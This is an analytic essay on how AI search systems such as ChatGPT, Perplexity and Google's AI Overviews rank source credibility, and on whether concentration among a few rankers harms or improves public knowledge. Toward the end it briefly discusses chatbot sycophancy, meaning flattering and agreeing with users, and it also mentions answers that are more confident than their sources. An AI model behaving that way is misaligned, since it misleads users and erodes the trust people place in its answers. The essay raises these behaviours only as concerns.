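# Concentration of epistemic authority when a few AI systems rank credibility

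## What it means for an AI system to rank credibility

An AI search system is a language model that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches the web, Perplexity, Google's Gemini assistant and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. No such system can weigh every page on the web equally. A credibility ranking is any step between the question and the answer, explicit or not, that gives one source more weight than another. The ranker is the company or system that does the ranking.

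Journalism scholars have long used "gatekeeper" for an editor who decides which stories to publish. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applies the term to AI search systems. A few companies run most of these systems.

### Taking someone's word

Ranking sources matters because people mostly cannot check things for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of things he believed without having any evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes another philosopher, C. A. J. Coady, who made the same point by noting that many people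 have never seen a baby born and few have examined the circulation of the blood.

In Hardwig's account of such cases, person A has looked into a claim and has evidence for it, while person B has not but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. Hardwig thought B was nonetheless rational to believe it, since a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred. But deferring is risky, because a speaker can lie or make mistakes and the hearer often has little to go on beyond the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Vulnerability Problem.

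Hardwig says that B can check up on A by asking a third person, C, which experts are good. But B then relies on C as well, so the chain is longer and B is no more independent. An AI search system is usually in C's position. It chooses among people who inspected the incinerator or attended the meeting, or who say they did, and passes on their word without having done either itself. Hardwig insists that the chain must still end with somebody who has the evidence.

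Epistemic authority is the standing of a person or system whose word others take as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has a more demanding notion. As Baril explains in a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons rather than adding to them, and would do so equally if the authority had believed the opposite. Zagzebski allows that thermometers and GPS devices can be authorities in this sense, so software can qualify without having a mind. The weaker definition is enough here, because a reader who counts an AI answer as one reason among several has already given it some authority. Baril doubts that Zagzebski's argument extends to moral and religious questions, where working things out for oneself may be part of living well. That doubt may apply to whether a council voted rightly,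 but not to whether it held a vote.

### One question, seven stages

Suppose a resident asks an AI search system whether the town council approved an incinerator. Four organisations have published web pages about it, and none is exactly lying. The council's minutes record outline approval, subject to a permit that the environmental regulator has yet to issue. The local newspaper's headline was "Council backs incinerator". The developer welcomed the approval in a press release, and a residents' campaign says on its website that the council has approved nothing.

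The first ranking happens in training, months before the system answers a question. A language model learns from a huge amount of text, in which some outlets appear mainly as sources that other writers quote, and others hardly appear at all. Google confirms in its guide for website owners that its generative search models learn patterns from publicly accessible pages. Training can leave a model with a source preference, a tendency to favour a claim because of the name attached to it. Experimenters measure this by changing the name and keeping the claim the same. A model probably learns little or nothing about a small-town newspaper. Sometimes the system answers from training alone. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, all from models in search mode, and found no record of a web search for 24% of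 those from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Gemini. Those models are now old, and some searches may not have been logged.

Next the system rewrites the question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically turns a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it calls on outside search providers. It may use the user's saved memories and approximate location to write these queries, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. Google calls its version query fan-out and gives the example of a lawn full of weeds, for which the model might search both for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Those two searches will return rather different websites, as would "planning committee minutes incinerator" and "incinerator residents anger". The choice of search terms determines which sources the system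 considers, although nobody would ordinarily call it a judgement of credibility.

Retrieval comes third, and it can reach only what the system's index and suppliers contain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT search uses third-party search providers and content that partners supply directly. The publisher partners it lists include Reuters, the Associated Press and the Financial Times. Other sites can appear if they allow OpenAI's crawler. Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible for an ordinary search result with a snippet. If the council's minutes are on an old server that blocks crawlers, the best evidence is left out for a reason unrelated to its reliability, and the newspaper gains weight by default.

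At the fourth stage, the system re-orders what it has found, and reliability is a stated aim. OpenAI ranks results by several factors meant to help users find "relevant, reliable information", and Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the company's core ranking systems as having the same purpose. How much each factor counts is less clear. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes how platforms select sources, write answers and display citations as often "black-box platform decisions".

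Google's first-page search results are a poor guide to which sources its AI Overviews cite. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the Overviews did not appear in the first-page results for the same query. The researchers infer that Overviews select sources through a separate mechanism. Fan-out may explain part of the gap, since a page can rank first for a rewritten query and not appear at all for the original. Either way, readers cannot tell how Google chose an Overview's sources from the search results below it.

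Fifth, the system has to deal with conflicting sources. The newspaper reports that the council approved the incinerator, and the campaign says it approved nothing. The model can side with one, report both, or explain that each is half right, but the last option requires the minutes, which were lost two stages earlier. In a real but more trivial case from Xu and colleagues' data, two pages cited in one Overview disagreed about whether the film *Good Grief* dated from 2023 or 2024, and the Overview gave 2024. When the team split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims, they found that the cited pages conflicted on only 1.4% of them. But that figure covers only conflicts in which both pages were cited, so it misses any that the system settled by dropping one side.

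Citation, the sixth stage, is the first whose results the reader sees, and it shows only some of the pages selected earlier. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 queries to each of four AI search systems and got no in-text citations in 8.8% of the responses. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against reading the displayed citations as a full record of what a system retrieved. Some ChatGPT answers include a Sources button that opens the cited pages "and other relevant links", which may show the reader part of what the earlier stages produced. However, OpenAI does not promise in its description to show every page considered or to explain why the rest were passed over.

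An AI system ranks credibility a final time when it words its answer. It relies fully on the newspaper if it writes "The council approved the incinerator," and less if it writes "local reports suggest." An answer can also be more confident than its sources. One Overview said the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave that time only for the previous year's ceremony and mentioned how long the event usually runs. Xu and colleagues classed this claim as vaguely supported. They judged 11.0% of all claims unsupported, including 7.0% that the cited pages did not address. For the rest of the unsupported claims, the pages contradicted the claim or one another.

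The resident reads a sentence and perhaps a few links. Most of the ranking has already happened out of sight, during training, rewriting, retrieval, re-ordering and the handling of conflict.

### What a list or a published rating leaves in view

An ordinary search engine also ranks credibility, and its formula is just as secret. If it puts the newspaper first, the developer second and the campaign sixth, fewer people will read the campaign's page, but its name and a line of its text are still on the screen. The resident can still decide that a group of angry neighbours might know something. With an AI answer, Xu and colleagues write, "the user sees a conclusion, not a list of candidates", so the rejected sources do not appear at all.

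Even in a traditional list of search results, a page fifty places down was absent for most practical purposes. Google still shows that list below the AI Overview. Users cannot switch Overviews off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* points them to a filter that shows only links. Few people seem to go on to the sources, though. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

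A published rating differs in that people can look it up and dispute it. To grade the pages that Overviews cite, Xu and colleagues used an existing set of scores for 11,520 web domains. Each score combines several expert and crowd ratings into one number between 0 and 1. Reuters gets 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. These scores may be wrong, and three decimal places are surely too precise. Still, an editor at the Times can look up the 0.859, ask what went into it and argue publicly for a higher score. The residents' campaign has no such number to dispute. There may not even be a fixed one, since the weight its page receives can change with the wording of the question.

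### Two kinds of concentration

People who worry about AI search often conflate source concentration, the degree to which a few outlets receive most of the citations, with ranker concentration, the degree to which a few systems do most of the ranking that people see. Either can be high while the other is low.

Google's Overviews show that a single company's system can choose every source without concentrating its citations heavily on a few. The five most-cited hosts received 20.0% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected, compared with 39.1% of the links on the accompanying first pages. The Overviews cited 7,479 hosts in all, more than half of them exactly once.

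The reverse would be twenty assistants from twenty independent firms that all answer news questions from the same two wire services. Nothing that extreme has turned up, but the evidence points somewhat in that direction. Allaham and Diakopoulos pooled the citations of systems from just four providers and calculated a Gini index of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means every domain gets the same number of citations and values approach 1 when a single domain gets them all. Yang found that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models favoured different news outlets, but that each provider's news citations were concentrated on relatively few.

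Concentration among sources and concentration among rankers cause different problems. If AI systems rely on only a few sources, a mistake at one wire service can end up in everybody's answers. If only a few systems rank credibility, one company's adjustment can raise or lower thousands of outlets overnight. Citations may be spread just as widely after the adjustment as before, so counting outlets would not reveal the change.

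### How many people use these systems

The best official user numbers come from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large online services to publish them. The European Commission lists ChatGPT at 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, the declared figure it used to class the service as a very large search engine in August 2026. PPC Land (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only other services in that category. The ChatGPT figure covers the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* disclosure gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

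User numbers have grown very fast. Search Engine Land reported 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous six months. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) gives a declared figure of 120.4 million by October 2025. These are the companies' own counts, which the Commission publishes without vouching for the method, and they may count a person who searched once in a month the same as one who searched every hour.

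Google's Overviews reach more people. The company put their audience at more than 2 billion people worldwide in July 2025, and these people did not have to choose an AI product to see them. Xu and colleagues sampled trending American searches, half of them about sport, and found that an Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Questions beginning with "did", like the resident's, produced one about 40% of the time, and the rates for politics and for law and government were below average. The resident might well have got an ordinary list of links on Google, whereas ChatGPT or Perplexity would usually have given a written answer.

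What power does an AI system gain when this many people rely on it to judge which sources are credible? Does that power belong to the company whose name is on the answer, the search providers and publishers that supply the content, or whoever learns to write pages that it ranks highly?

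## The case that a few rankers hold a dangerous power

Scholars worried about who ranks the web long before AI assistants existed. In 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* that search engines raise political as well as technical questions. They found that search engines systematically favoured some sites and types of site, partly by design and partly by accident. People who find everything by searching never see the sites that don't come up, so the companies that rank sites also shape what the web is. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that this bias would narrow the web's role in society, contrary to both its basic architecture and the ideals that had won it support.

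They also doubted that the market would correct the problem. Users have no reason to leave a search engine for omitting a page they never knew existed. Yang looked at 1,534 cases in which users chose between two AI answers that both cited news, and found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources significantly affected the choice. But the systems rarely cited low-credibility outlets, so users had few chances to reject an answer for citing one.

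### From a list to one answer

Later critics think that a written answer gives the ranker more power than a list does. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a move from navigation to synthesis, with a single answer "delivered in one voice". *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) says that a search engine whose ranking people could contest is becoming an "answer authority". On this view, the system takes over the work of comparing sources, which users once did at least some of the time.

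Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, give the example of someone who is about to lose their home and asks who can help them avoid eviction. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list shows this range, and the user may notice that some of the offers look suspicious. A language model might instead combine any of these pages into one paragraph. Shah and Bender were criticising proposals that predate ChatGPT, and some of their technical objections are now outdated. But this objection would still apply to a more accurate model, because even an answer that names an excellent charity may not show the user that predatory organisations also offer help.

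They also argue that a direct answer seems final and tends to leave the question's assumptions unchallenged. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. A list of links would at least have made it easier to see whose opinion that was.

Wording may add to the effect. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that the ratio of certain to tentative language was 0.39 in answers from a GPT model without search and 0.49 in answers from two systems with search. The researchers conclude that AI search makes answers more assertive than their sources warrant. But both ratios describe answers, so comparing them does not directly measure how far an answer departs from its sources. A more telling finding is that the systems drew disproportionately on sources with confident, causal language and neglected highly subjective ones.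 A careful page may therefore be used less because it hedges.

### Outlets, readers and public institutions

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) defines social power as a socially situated capacity to control what others do. In one of her examples, a university teacher has power over students through grading only because employers and others take notice of the grades. A ranker's power likewise depends on readers acting on its rankings.

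Outlets depend on rankers for visibility and income. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, describes a test of four AI tools on 100 news queries. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an Overview. The test was small, and the BBC was absent partly because it had tried to stop AI companies from using its content. But outlets risk disappearing from the answers if they block these companies, and losing the visits that pay for their journalism if they don't. IPPR reports that publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years.

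Rankers can also influence outlets without demoting them. Fricker points out that a traffic warden affects where people park even on days when she issues no fines. A publisher who rewrites a page to suit what an AI system seems to rank highly is responding to the same kind of power.

This power affects what readers believe. *Position* (2026) draws on older research into automation, which found that people tend to accept a machine's confident recommendations too readily and check less for themselves, especially when they are short of time. The resident who asked whether the council had approved an incinerator might be told "yes" or "yes, subject to a permit". Both answers may rely on genuine sources, but a resident who gets the second knows there is still a decision to contest.

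Public institutions stand to gain because AI systems may treat their statements as fact. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested how four models responded to claims attributed to more and less authoritative sources. On clearly false claims, all four moved further towards the claim as the source became more prestigious, by one to two points on the study's scale when the source was the World Health Organization. On absolutist claims, however, a more authoritative source pushed the models further away. An institution's name can therefore move a model towards a claim or away from it, and the institution has no control over which happens.

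People who disagree with an institution have more to fear from AI rankers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) holds that trust in institutions is generally good, but warns that lobbyists can capture them and that they can drown out marginalised people who know better. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, recall the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take its water from the polluted Flint River. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic investigators found dangerous levels of lead. An AI system that treated official statements as fact would probably have told residents that their water was safe.

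### When the judges make the same mistake

A reader who distrusts one AI system can ask another, but this helps less if the systems tend to be wrong about the same cases (correlated error).

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they err independently on half the questions and together on the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

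| How the judges err | Majority is right | All three are wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| Half and half | 84.8% | 10.4% | 86.3% |
| Always together | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

The majority vote loses only about five points in the half-and-half case, but the judges are all wrong together thirteen times as often as independent ones. A reader who gets the same answer from three assistants will feel sure of it. But the reader cannot tell from the answers how the systems' errors are related, and so cannot tell whether that confidence is justified.

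Rankers from different companies may still make the same errors. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models from different providers rewrote people's texts on contested topics as improved social media posts. The models tended to shift the posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The models were rewriting texts rather than ranking them, so the experiment shows only that rival firms' models can share a bias.

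Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can be harmful for everyone to use the best ranker available, even though a single ranker that was right 90% of the time would narrowly beat the majority of three independent judges. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual fear is that, like a field planted with a single crop, they will all fail together when something unexpected happens, but Kleinberg and Raghavan found that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

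In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms an identical ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list is on average better than the second name on it.
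- The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. This algorithm must be more accurate than the evaluators because, under the first condition, the firm would prefer an independent list at equal accuracy. If the firm uses its evaluator and the rival then switches to one too, the firm gains, by the second condition. The same is true for the rival, so both do better than when they shared the algorithm. If the algorithm then becomes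 very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it, but both still end up worse off than if they had both used evaluators.

The theorem does not carry over directly to AI search, because two AI systems can cite the same page, while two firms cannot hire the same person. In another, closer example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, a committee has hired its favourite candidate and wants one more. It can hire the second candidate on its list, or meet again the next day and form a new, independent ranking. If the first condition holds, it should meet again. A reader who wants a second opinion has a similar reason to look for a ranker that learned from different material than the first.

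*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk overall. This is somewhat reassuring about average outcomes, but not about what happens to a candidate whom every employer's software rejects or a website that every assistant ignores.

### Credibility deficits

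Such a website suffers what Fricker calls a credibility deficit, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. In her example, a speaker's accent seldom makes a hearer reject an obvious truth, but it can lower the speaker's credibility just enough for the hearer to miss a piece of knowledge. Suppose the residents' campaign had been the only site to mention the incinerator's missing permit. A system that gave the page little weight because few other sites quoted it would have created a credibility deficit, and its users would not have learned that the permit was missing.

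Ranking also makes credibility scarce. Fricker says credibility is not normally finite, since a hearer can believe every witness who deserves to be believed. But an answer with room for four citations leaves out a fifth page, however reliable. Sources then have to compete, and giving a famous outlet too much credibility can leave too little for an obscure one.

It is harder to say whether this is an injustice. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) quotes Fricker's definition, under which a speaker suffers testimonial injustice only if the credibility deficit is due to "identity prejudice in the hearer". Fricker excludes innocent mistakes. She imagines a philosopher who looks someone up on the web, takes him for a medic and discounts his views on ethics, when he is an ethicist employed by a medical department. The philosopher has made an unlucky error and done him no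 real wrong. A model that underrates a small-town newspaper because it has no information about it seems to make a similar mistake.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that some credibility deficits arise because groups have unequal access to the markers of credibility, and that these deficits need structural remedies rather than more virtuous hearers (Christman 2012, *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*). A local newspaper that no national outlet quotes lacks such a marker, however good its reporting is. Kay and colleagues make a related point about training data. Models are more likely to reproduce the voices that already dominate online, which makes those voices more dominant. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced against the newspaper, but a company that knows about the pattern and leaves it alone is not making an innocent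 mistake.

Language can work in the same way. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts it as testimonial injustice when models systematically downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognise what people write in non-dominant languages. Yang cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, which found that Copilot relied heavily on British and American English-language sources whatever language the question was in. The study covered only one product and one election, but its result is what we would expect if the argument is right.

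Fricker sees a political danger in such deficits. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that citizens are not free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment, and that police, juries and complaints panels must be able to give them one. A campaign group that AI systems ignore can still address the council, but it will have more trouble persuading neighbours who have asked an assistant and think they know the facts.

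### Power without accountability

Some critics object to rankers' power even when rankers use it well. Their argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that individuals need some "counter-control" over algorithms and the companies behind them. Fricker agrees that power exists even while nobody is using it, but adds that using it need not be bad for anyone.

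*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) objects to private computational power without relying on the republican idea, because it holds that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. It argues that if A has power over B, B risks wrongful interference and the two do not stand as equals, and that if A has power over everyone else, the society is not governing itself. These objections could apply even to a ranker that had never treated a source unfairly. Its owners could change their policy next year, publishers would still have to meet its standards, and the public would have had no say in those standards.

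Critics add that the companies that run rankers explain very little. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries that Google answered with AI had risen from 1% to 66%. They note that companies rarely announce such decisions. Pattison and colleagues point out that if an AI Overview gets the rules of a public park wrong, people have no ready way to correct it.

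The natural reply is that people depend on others whenever they divide intellectual labour. They have long relied on doctors, editors and encyclopedias that could mislead them, and Hardwig thought such reliance rational. If this dependence counts as domination, then dentists dominate their patients, which seems implausible.

Defenders of the argument answer that they object to dependence without any check. A dental patient can get a second opinion, complain to a regulator or sue. A newspaper editor answers to fewer people, but readers can see what a rival paper printed. With an AI system, the reader does not see the rejected sources, the people behind a source may never learn that it was rejected, and a second system may share the first one's errors. The objection therefore weakens as outsiders become able to inspect a ranker's decisions and get them changed, and as readers gain access to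 rankers whose errors are independent.

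## The case that a few good rankers improve public knowledge

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the British philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence over public opinion away from experts, and that language models are moving some of it back. Critics of AI rankers tend to compare an AI answer with a list of links, or with a public that weighs sources for itself, but Williams thinks the realistic alternative is a social media feed. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* summarises his point as being that language models only need to do better than such a feed.

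### What the feeds replaced

Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argued that newspapers and broadcasters used to keep many popular views out of circulation, and that social media removed these gatekeepers and revealed that a lot of people already held those views. This explanation is less flattering to the public than the usual complaint that algorithms manipulate people and spread misinformation. The version in Public Seminar (2025) adds that it is awkward for liberals, who think of democracy as good.

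The 2026 essay builds on that account. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams as saying that gatekeepers in Western democracies had held back "xenophobia, conspiracy theories, and quack science". Williams also accepts part of the usual complaint. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he thinks that likes and reposts turned political commentary into a performance, and that algorithms built to maximise engagement often promote alarming and divisive messages. A 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, quoted in Asia Times, supports this. It found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other side, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

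A feed is also a ranker, and it gives weight to whatever holds attention. Williams does not think feeds made everyone stupider. People could choose among sources, and the small minority who wanted very good information found more of it than before.

### Why AI companies might want accurate answers

Williams's case for language models starts with commercial incentives. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and partisan or false answers would lose them customers of all political persuasions and expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) contrasts this with YouTube, which loses no money on a flat-Earth video and may earn more from it than from a lecture on astrophysics. But no law firm will pay for false summaries of case law, however entertaining. A company could in theory build a model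 that was careful with lawyers and told everyone else what they wanted to hear, but Vox thinks this is hard to do without damaging the product that the lawyers pay for.

Training pushes in the same direction. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists Wikipedia, the New York Times, Google Patents and the PLOS scientific journals among the largest sources in the data behind two early models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. Companies then train their models further to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more simply that so many models end up near the middle because their makers all need as much text as they can get, and "there is only one internet". Williams's hope rests partly on this overlap in training data, and so does the critics' fear, because the overlap is also a reason to expect correlated errors.

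Human experts have little time for strangers' questions and can be rude or condescending when they reply. A language model can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism with one doubtful parent and address each doubt as it comes up. Vox adds that people lose face when they admit a mistake in front of others, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. It cites a 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories durably revised their beliefs after debating a chatbot.

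Hvylya reports that Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says his own extensive use of language models did the most to convince him. He expects an effect only "at the margin" and thinks an immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

### One picture of reality

In January 2026 a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk said she had tried to run people over. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, whether the video of the shooting showed this, and Grok said it did not. Dylan Matthews, a former Vox writer, reports in *Pro-social media* that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He takes this as a sign that language models are a "converging" medium, one that brings people's views of reality closer together.

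In his account, a feed shows each user a different selection, tailored to what that user finds gripping. A chatbot behaves much the same way for everyone until the user gives it context, and most people give it very little. Two people who disagree about a video can both ask the same system. They may not believe the answer, but on average it pushes them in the same direction.

Matthews compares this with American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. He contrasts them with the printing press, which let Protestants spread their ideas and let scholars set contradictory texts side by side. The Argument disputes the printing half of that contrast, since printing also standardised English and made centralised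 record-keeping possible. People may well use chatbots to argue for opposite conclusions, but The Argument points out that they will be using the same handful of models. Ranking can therefore stay concentrated even when readers disagree a great deal.

The idea behind Williams's version goes back over a century to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to know at first hand. Hardwig's account of expertise starts from the same point. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" that would assemble facts scientifically and explain them to officials and citizens. As Hvylya recounts, Williams thinks Silicon Valley has accidentally built something like these bureaus while pursuing profit. Its version has the advantage of answering a citizen's particular question, but it also has the main weakness of Lippmann's plan, which assumed that experts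 would serve the public.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tested whether the most popular chatbots push people toward or away from extreme views. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. The test used tens of thousands of responses about policy preferences and social and political beliefs from a large survey of Americans, which MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* identifies as the Cooperative Election Study. Burn-Murdoch had already used the same responses to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

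According to Hvylya, Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, which pushed most of them to the right but moderated hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled users about equally hard towards the centre-left.

The "people" in this test were language models. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, gave half of them opinions taken from the survey, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's final position as a weighted average of the user's original position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

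Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but that study measured how far models could move people when instructed to persuade, and it found no universal shift of 20%. Rosen-Birch adds that nobody has shown that simulated users change their minds the way real ones do, and that the analysis omits sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users.

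A small calculation helps show how much each objection weakens the case. In this example, political opinion runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and two users start at +8 and −8, a gap of 16. Each then moves 20% of the way towards the chatbot's answer.

| What the chatbot does | Answer to the user at +8 | Answer to the user at −8 | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both users the same answer | −1 | −1 | 12.8 |
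| Goes halfway to meet each user | +4 | −4 | 14.4 |
| Agrees with each user | +8 | −8 | 16.0 |
| Outdoes each user | +10 | −10 | 16.8 |

If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the formula guarantees that users converge. Even a weight of 5% would narrow the gap, to 15.2. Because the weight is arbitrary, the formula can't reliably estimate how much chatbots depolarise people, but the choice of weight doesn't affect the direction. Sycophancy is a more serious objection because it can cancel or reverse the effect. The chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's simulation pulled away from the extremes even with simulated users who held strong opinions. That is some evidence against the objection, but it is weak evidence of how a chatbot responds to a real person after months of conversation. Sycophancy is also Matthews's biggest doubt, though he suspects it becomes dangerous only for a minority of users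 who have given the chatbot a lot of context.

Grok also differs from the others, so if conservatives choose Grok and progressives choose GPT, people at the extremes may still move closer together while moderates move apart. With Grok at +2 and GPT at −2, moderates who started at +1 and −1 would finish at +1.2 and −1.2.

The evidence shows only that chatbots' answers to these questions tend to be less extreme than the views of the most radical respondents. It doesn't establish that the answers are closer to expert opinion, since many policy questions are about what people want, which experts can't settle. The social media half of the comparison is weak too. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) complains that Burn-Murdoch neither supports the claim that social media is populist nor explains what it means. Even if radicals post more than other people, posting may not have made them radical.

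Researchers also disagree about what will happen to real opinions. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel write that they want the optimistic story to be true but expect the opposite. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will keep reading little political news.

### When the experts are wrong

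Even if chatbots do bring people together, the benefit depends on what they come to agree on. In Matthews's own example, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things without trouble. Americans in 1961 had a shared picture of reality, but Matthews calls it a "limited and slanted consensus".

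Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models may reduce the diversity of views in society. How much this matters depends on the question. Many researchers have tested whether vaccines cause autism, and their consensus is a far better guide than a social media feed. The officials in Flint who dismissed complaints about the water had only their official authority, with no comparable research to support them.

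The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will weaken experts' power over everyone else. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for Covid-19 and answered critics by saying that he was a doctor and they were not. Page's prediction is compatible with Williams's if influence moves from individual experts to the consensus of their field. A patient who can ask an AI what other researchers found has less reason to defer to Raoult. But the same patient also has less reason to listen to dissenting experts who are right, such as the academics who contradicted the authorities when they found lead in Flint's water.

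### Whether accuracy will keep paying

The commercial argument is strongest where customers discover mistakes. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case will learn of the error from the judge, but a resident who is wrongly told that an incinerator has full approval may never find out. Market pressure may therefore do a lot to improve answers that users can check, but, as Introna and Nissenbaum argued about search engines, it may do little to improve the choice of sources.

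The business model could also change. Vox suggests that a company losing the competition for business customers might turn to engagement instead, and build a chatbot that flatters its users as social media feeds do. Matthews hopes that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed by sycophantic chatbots will discourage this. Vox also points out that chatbots take revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they depend on, so even a company that keeps trying to be accurate could have less and less reporting to draw on.

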